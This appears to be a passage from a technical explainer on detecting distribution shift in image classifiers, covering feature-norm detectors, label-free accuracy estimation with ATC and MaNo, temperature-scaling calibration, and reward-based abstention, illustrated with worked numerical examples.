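These figures do not measure whether a detector would flag a familiar object under a shift. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* tests this with noisy CIFAR-100 images as the inputs to detect. Its detector rescales every feature vector to length 1 and splits it into two parts, one along the directions with the most variance in training and one along the remaining directions. It then measures the distance to nearby training vectors in each part and puts the two distances on a common scale. Under Gaussian noise, it reached an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 79.7% for the baseline. The score does not use the original feature norm, so the norm is not necessary for detecting this shift.

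In that test, flagging any noisy image counts as correct, even if the network classifies the image correctly. This suits an operator checking whether a camera is failing, but someone deciding which predictions to distrust needs a detector that separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested these two abilities separately. They used a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned, pretrained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each network on four sets of source images. For novel classes, they compared the unfamiliar images only with source images that the network had classified correctly. In the other test, they measured how well each score distinguished correct from incorrect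 predictions on new source images.

Scores based on the predicted probabilities, including the highest probability itself, were best at finding wrong predictions in both the convolutional network and the transformer. They were less successful at detecting novel classes far from the training data. For these classes, the best scores for the convolutional network compared the feature vector with class boundaries or typical training vectors. For the transformer, two other scores did consistently well, one of which was GradNorm, which measures the size of a gradient with respect to the network's weights.

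The comparison includes neither the plain feature norm nor NAN, but it does include GradNorm, which is closely related. The gradient with respect to the head's weights is the feature vector multiplied by a list of numbers that depends only on the predicted probabilities, so its size is a norm of the feature vector times a measure of confidence. GradNorm's good results on transformers may come partly from the feature norm, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of confidence.

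A threshold on the norm alone can catch only the mistakes that come with short feature vectors. Suppose a feature vector of length 10 points exactly halfway between the dog and cat weight vectors. The two logits are equal, so the network can only guess, yet the norm is typical. The highest probability is low in this case because it depends on the vector's direction as well as its length.

Medical images are a more realistic test because hospitals change scanners and patient groups. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe two earlier benchmarks. One covered skin photographs, chest X-rays, microscope images and lung scans under noise, changes of source and unseen forms of a disease. No advanced score consistently beat the classifier's highest class probability at finding wrong predictions. The other tested 24 detectors on 14 medical data sets and found that methods developed for everyday photographs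 often failed, while scores based on features mostly outperformed those based on probabilities. The results are compatible because the second benchmark measured detection of unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong predictions. Both used previously collected images, so they do not show how many useful alarms a detector would raise in a working hospital.

### Most flags can be false alarms

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common shifted inputs are, although the AUROC and the false-positive rate do not. Suppose 2% of a classifier's inputs are shifted, and a norm threshold flags 60% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would flag 120 of the 200 shifted ones and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only about 20% of the flagged inputs would be shifted.

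| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not shifted | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 610 flags, about one in five, are on shifted inputs. When shifted inputs are rare, reducing false alarms raises this share more than catching a few more shifted inputs does. If the detector catches 85% of the shifted inputs instead of 60%, the share of correct flags rises from 20% to 26%. If it still catches 60% but flags only 1% of the ordinary inputs, the share rises to 55%.

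The flags are even less useful for finding mistakes. Suppose the classifier is right on 96% of ordinary inputs and 60% of shifted ones, so it makes 392 mistakes on ordinary inputs and 80 on shifted ones. If the detector flags right and wrong predictions equally often within each group, it catches about 20 of the mistakes on ordinary inputs and 48 of those on shifted inputs, or 14% of all 472. It would catch more if wrong predictions had shorter feature vectors than right ones within each group, which an operator can check on labelled data.

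The same weak detector can be useful for monitoring a whole stream. With no shifted inputs, it would flag about 500 of 10,000, with a typical random variation of about 22. The 610 flags in the example are a clear sign that something has changed, even though most of them are false alarms. If the share of shifted inputs rises to 20%, the detector flags 1,600 inputs, and three quarters of the flags are correct.

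The operator cannot easily estimate the share of shifted inputs from the number of flags. Doing so requires knowing that the detector catches 60% of shifted inputs, and this rate will be different for fog, a new camera or a new species.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An operator may care more about whether accuracy over the whole batch is still acceptable than about individual inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposes Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) to estimate that accuracy. ATC gives each image a score, such as its highest class probability, and chooses a threshold so that the share of labelled source images scoring above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. It then uses the share of target images above the same threshold to estimate accuracy on the target images.

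Suppose the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 source images, so 900 images must be above the threshold. Of these, the classifier gets 860 right and 40 wrong. Of the 100 images below, it gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Using the threshold to predict which images are classified correctly therefore gives 80 errors, but the 40 in each direction cancel, so the accuracy estimate of 90% is exact.

In the target, 700 of 1,000 images are above the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 70%. The estimate is correct only if the errors still cancel:

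estimate − true accuracy = share wrong but above the threshold − share right but below it

If 150 of the 700 images above the threshold are wrong and 30 of the 300 below it are right, the true accuracy is 58%, 12 points lower than ATC's estimate of 70%. Shortcuts can easily cause this error, because a network may be very confident when it mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird.

Short feature vectors can also make ATC underestimate accuracy. Suppose a classifier has two classes with equal biases, and the correct class's logit for an image is 4 higher than the other's, which gives it a probability of 98%. If the shift halves the feature norm without changing the feature vector's direction, the gap drops to 2 and the probability to 88%. With a threshold of 90%, ATC would now count this image as wrong, although the predicted label is still right. If the shift does this to many images, ATC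 will estimate a loss of accuracy that has not happened.

### From logit size to an accuracy score

Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, use the sizes of the logits more directly. A logit without a bias is proportional to the signed distance between the feature vector and the boundary where that logit is 0. They assume that good class boundaries run through regions with few inputs, so large distances should go with correct predictions. Their method, MaNo (short for matrix norm), first turns each input's logits into positive shares p that sum to 1. It then combines the shares of all classes for all target inputs:

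score = (average of p⁴)^(1/4)

With two classes, the score is 0.5 if the shares are equal for every input and about 0.83 if they are always 0.99 and 0.01. Xie and colleagues prove that a higher score means a lower average entropy of the shares, so despite its name, MaNo measures how decisive the predictions are, not the average feature norm.

MaNo's main innovation is how it computes the shares. A softmax uses exponentials, which can turn a modest error in a logit into extreme confidence. When predictions over the batch as a whole are not very confident, MaNo replaces the exponential of each logit q with the first three terms of its Taylor series, 1 + q + q²/2. It then subtracts the smallest of these values from each of them and divides the results by their sum. The table shows how this affects the top share for the logits 4, 2 and 0 as the feature vector gets longer, assuming no biases.

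| Feature norm | Top share, softmax | Top share, truncated series |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 75% |
| Doubled | 98% | 77% |
| Ten times as long | Nearly 100% | 79% |

With the truncated series, the top share approaches 80% as the vector gets longer, because the shares of a long vector depend almost entirely on the ratios between its logits. The series therefore discards most of the information about length and keeps the information about direction. However, it also gives a logit of −4 the same value as a logit of 2, so a class that the network considers very unlikely can receive a sizeable share.

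Xie and colleagues trained three networks on each source and tested them on many target sets with the same classes. The table shows the percentage of variation in true accuracy that each score accounts for (R²), averaged over the networks. Like Office-Home, PACS and DomainNet each contain one set of classes in several visual styles. In Entity-13, the test sets contain new kinds of object within each trained class.

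| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 92.6 | 99.6 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 98.1 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Entity-13 | 81.7 | 84.7 | 99.3 |
| Office-Home | 76.8 | 48.0 | 85.4 |
| DomainNet | 67.1 | 50.7 | 89.9 |
| PACS | 43.7 | 48.6 | 89.1 |

All three scores follow accuracy closely on artificial corruptions. On changes of style, ATC accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy, and MaNo does much better. The truncated series seems to explain MaNo's advantage on PACS. With a ResNet-18, MaNo's R² was 54.1% with an ordinary softmax and 82.7% with its own rule for choosing between softmax and the series. On Office-Home, the choice made almost no difference. So where the network's confidence was misleading, MaNo did better when it largely ignored feature length.

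A method can have a high R² and still give estimates far from the true accuracy. If it estimated 80%, 70% and 60% for three target sets with accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40%, its R² would be 100% even though every estimate was 20 points too high. ATC produces an accuracy estimate, whereas MaNo produces a score that the operator must convert into one using labelled examples of other shifts. Xie and colleagues did this by fitting a line to scores and accuracies on corrupted ImageNet images. The line also predicted accuracy well on ImageNetV2 images with ten new corruptions, and they report that MaNo had smaller average errors than competing methods. However, a line fitted to images with noise and blur may not predict accuracy well on images from a new hospital.

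### Calibration under shift

Confidence-based estimates and decisions need probabilities that match how often the classifier is right. Xie and colleagues found that their ResNet-18 was well calibrated on Office-Home but poorly calibrated on PACS, so good calibration under one change of style does not guarantee it under another.

Developers usually correct miscalibrated probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T fitted on labelled source data. If the final layer has no biases, this has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing every feature norm by T. Suppose that in a two-class problem, source images with a logit lead of 4 are classified correctly 88% of the time, but their predicted probability is 98%. Setting T = 2 reduces the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%, which matches the accuracy.

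Now suppose that similar target images are correct only 70% of the time. What happens to calibration depends on their feature norms.

| Target feature norm | Lead after dividing by T | Probability | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 88% | 70% |
| Halved | 1 | 73% | 70% |
| A quarter as long | 0.5 | 62% | 70% |

A fall in the norm can therefore keep a classifier roughly calibrated, but only if it matches the fall in accuracy. The low-rank explanation for short features doesn't guarantee that match. If accuracy falls but the norm doesn't, the classifier is overconfident, and if the norm falls too far, it is underconfident. The developer needs target labels to find the temperature that fits the target data (about 4.7 when the norm is unchanged).

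### Rewards for abstaining

Sometimes the best response to a doubtful input is to pass it to a person. Kang and colleagues studied this as a game in which the network receives a reward of +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a prediction has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

Suppose a classifier scores 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct is above 80%. A classifier that never abstains averages 0.75 per input at 95% accuracy and −1 at 60%, so under a shift severe enough to reduce accuracy to 60%, it would do better to abstain every time.

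Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict the reward of every option. For CIFAR-10, it has eleven outputs, ten for the classes and one for abstaining, and it chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. Training minimises squared error, so the best constant output for each option is its average reward over the training images. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class is right for one image in ten:

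average reward = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The average reward is 0 for abstaining and −3.5 for choosing any given class. If shifted inputs move the network's outputs towards these averages, abstaining eventually has the highest output. For example, a clear picture of a car should give predicted rewards of 1 for "car", −4 for every other class and 0 for abstaining. If a shift moves all the outputs halfway to the averages, they become −1.25, −3.75 and 0, so the network abstains. It would still choose "car" if the outputs had moved less than about 22% of the way.

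An ordinary classifier does not start abstaining when its features shrink. Kang and colleagues trained one with cross-entropy to predict the best option for each training image. That option is always the true class, because a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, so "abstain" never occurs as a training label. The best constant output therefore gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% and abstaining a probability of 0. As the outputs approach it, the classifier becomes less certain which class to choose but still chooses one.

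The reward-predicting network and an ordinary classifier were compared on CIFAR-10, Office-Home and two data sets with new kinds of object within the trained classes. All the shifted inputs belonged to trained classes. As the shift grew, the reward-predicting network abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never did. The two earned similar rewards on source data, but the reward-predicting network's advantage grew with the shift. Its rewards also came fairly close to those of a third method, which calibrated a classifier on the shifted data and abstained whenever the highest probability fell below the best threshold.

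That third method used target labels, which an operator would not have, so it shows only what is possible. The experiment did not test the obvious alternative of calibrating an ordinary classifier on source data and abstaining when its confidence is below 80%. The results show that the ordinary classifier failed to abstain because of its training objective and decision rule, but they do not show that predicting rewards is better than a simple confidence threshold. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably not the best available.

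The default also depends on the class frequencies. If one class makes up more than 80% of the training data, always choosing it earns more than abstaining, and a network whose outputs move towards the constants will choose that class. For the classifier trained in the forest with 80% deer, "deer" and "abstain" would tie at 0. The method also doesn't help when the outputs do not move towards the constants, as with the adversarial digits that produced larger activations.

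### What an operator can infer from falling norms

While the network and its preprocessing stay the same, each input has a fixed feature norm. If new inputs came from the same distribution as before, their norms would also have the same distribution as before. A fall in the average norm that is too large to be due to chance therefore shows that the inputs have changed. This conclusion requires neither labels nor a theory of why norms fall.

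A drop in feature norms does not identify its cause, which could be fog, a new camera, new kinds of animal, or more pictures from a class that always had short feature vectors. Comparing the norms within each predicted class can help identify a change in class frequencies, although the predictions may be wrong. Looking at a sample of the inputs with the shortest vectors may be quicker, since a person can often recognise fog or an unfamiliar animal at a glance.

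The operator also cannot infer from smaller norms whether accuracy has fallen, or by how much. If the feature vectors only get shorter and the class biases are equal, every predicted label stays the same, but if their directions have changed too, accuracy may have fallen sharply. Accuracy can also fall while norms stay steady, because a misleading background can leave the norm unchanged and a new labelling rule does not affect the features at all.

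To find out, the operator needs some labels, and the flags can help to decide which inputs to label. Suppose a norm threshold flags 16% of the inputs in a new batch. The operator labels 100 random flagged inputs and 100 random unflagged ones, and finds that the classifier is right on 50% of the first and 90% of the second. The estimated accuracy is

0.16 × 50% + 0.84 × 90% = 83.6%

with a margin of error of about 5 points. The flagged inputs are five times as likely to be wrong, so they are a good place to send a human reviewer first. But the unflagged inputs are so much more numerous that they still contain slightly more than half of all the mistakes, and an operator who labelled only the flagged ones would never see them.
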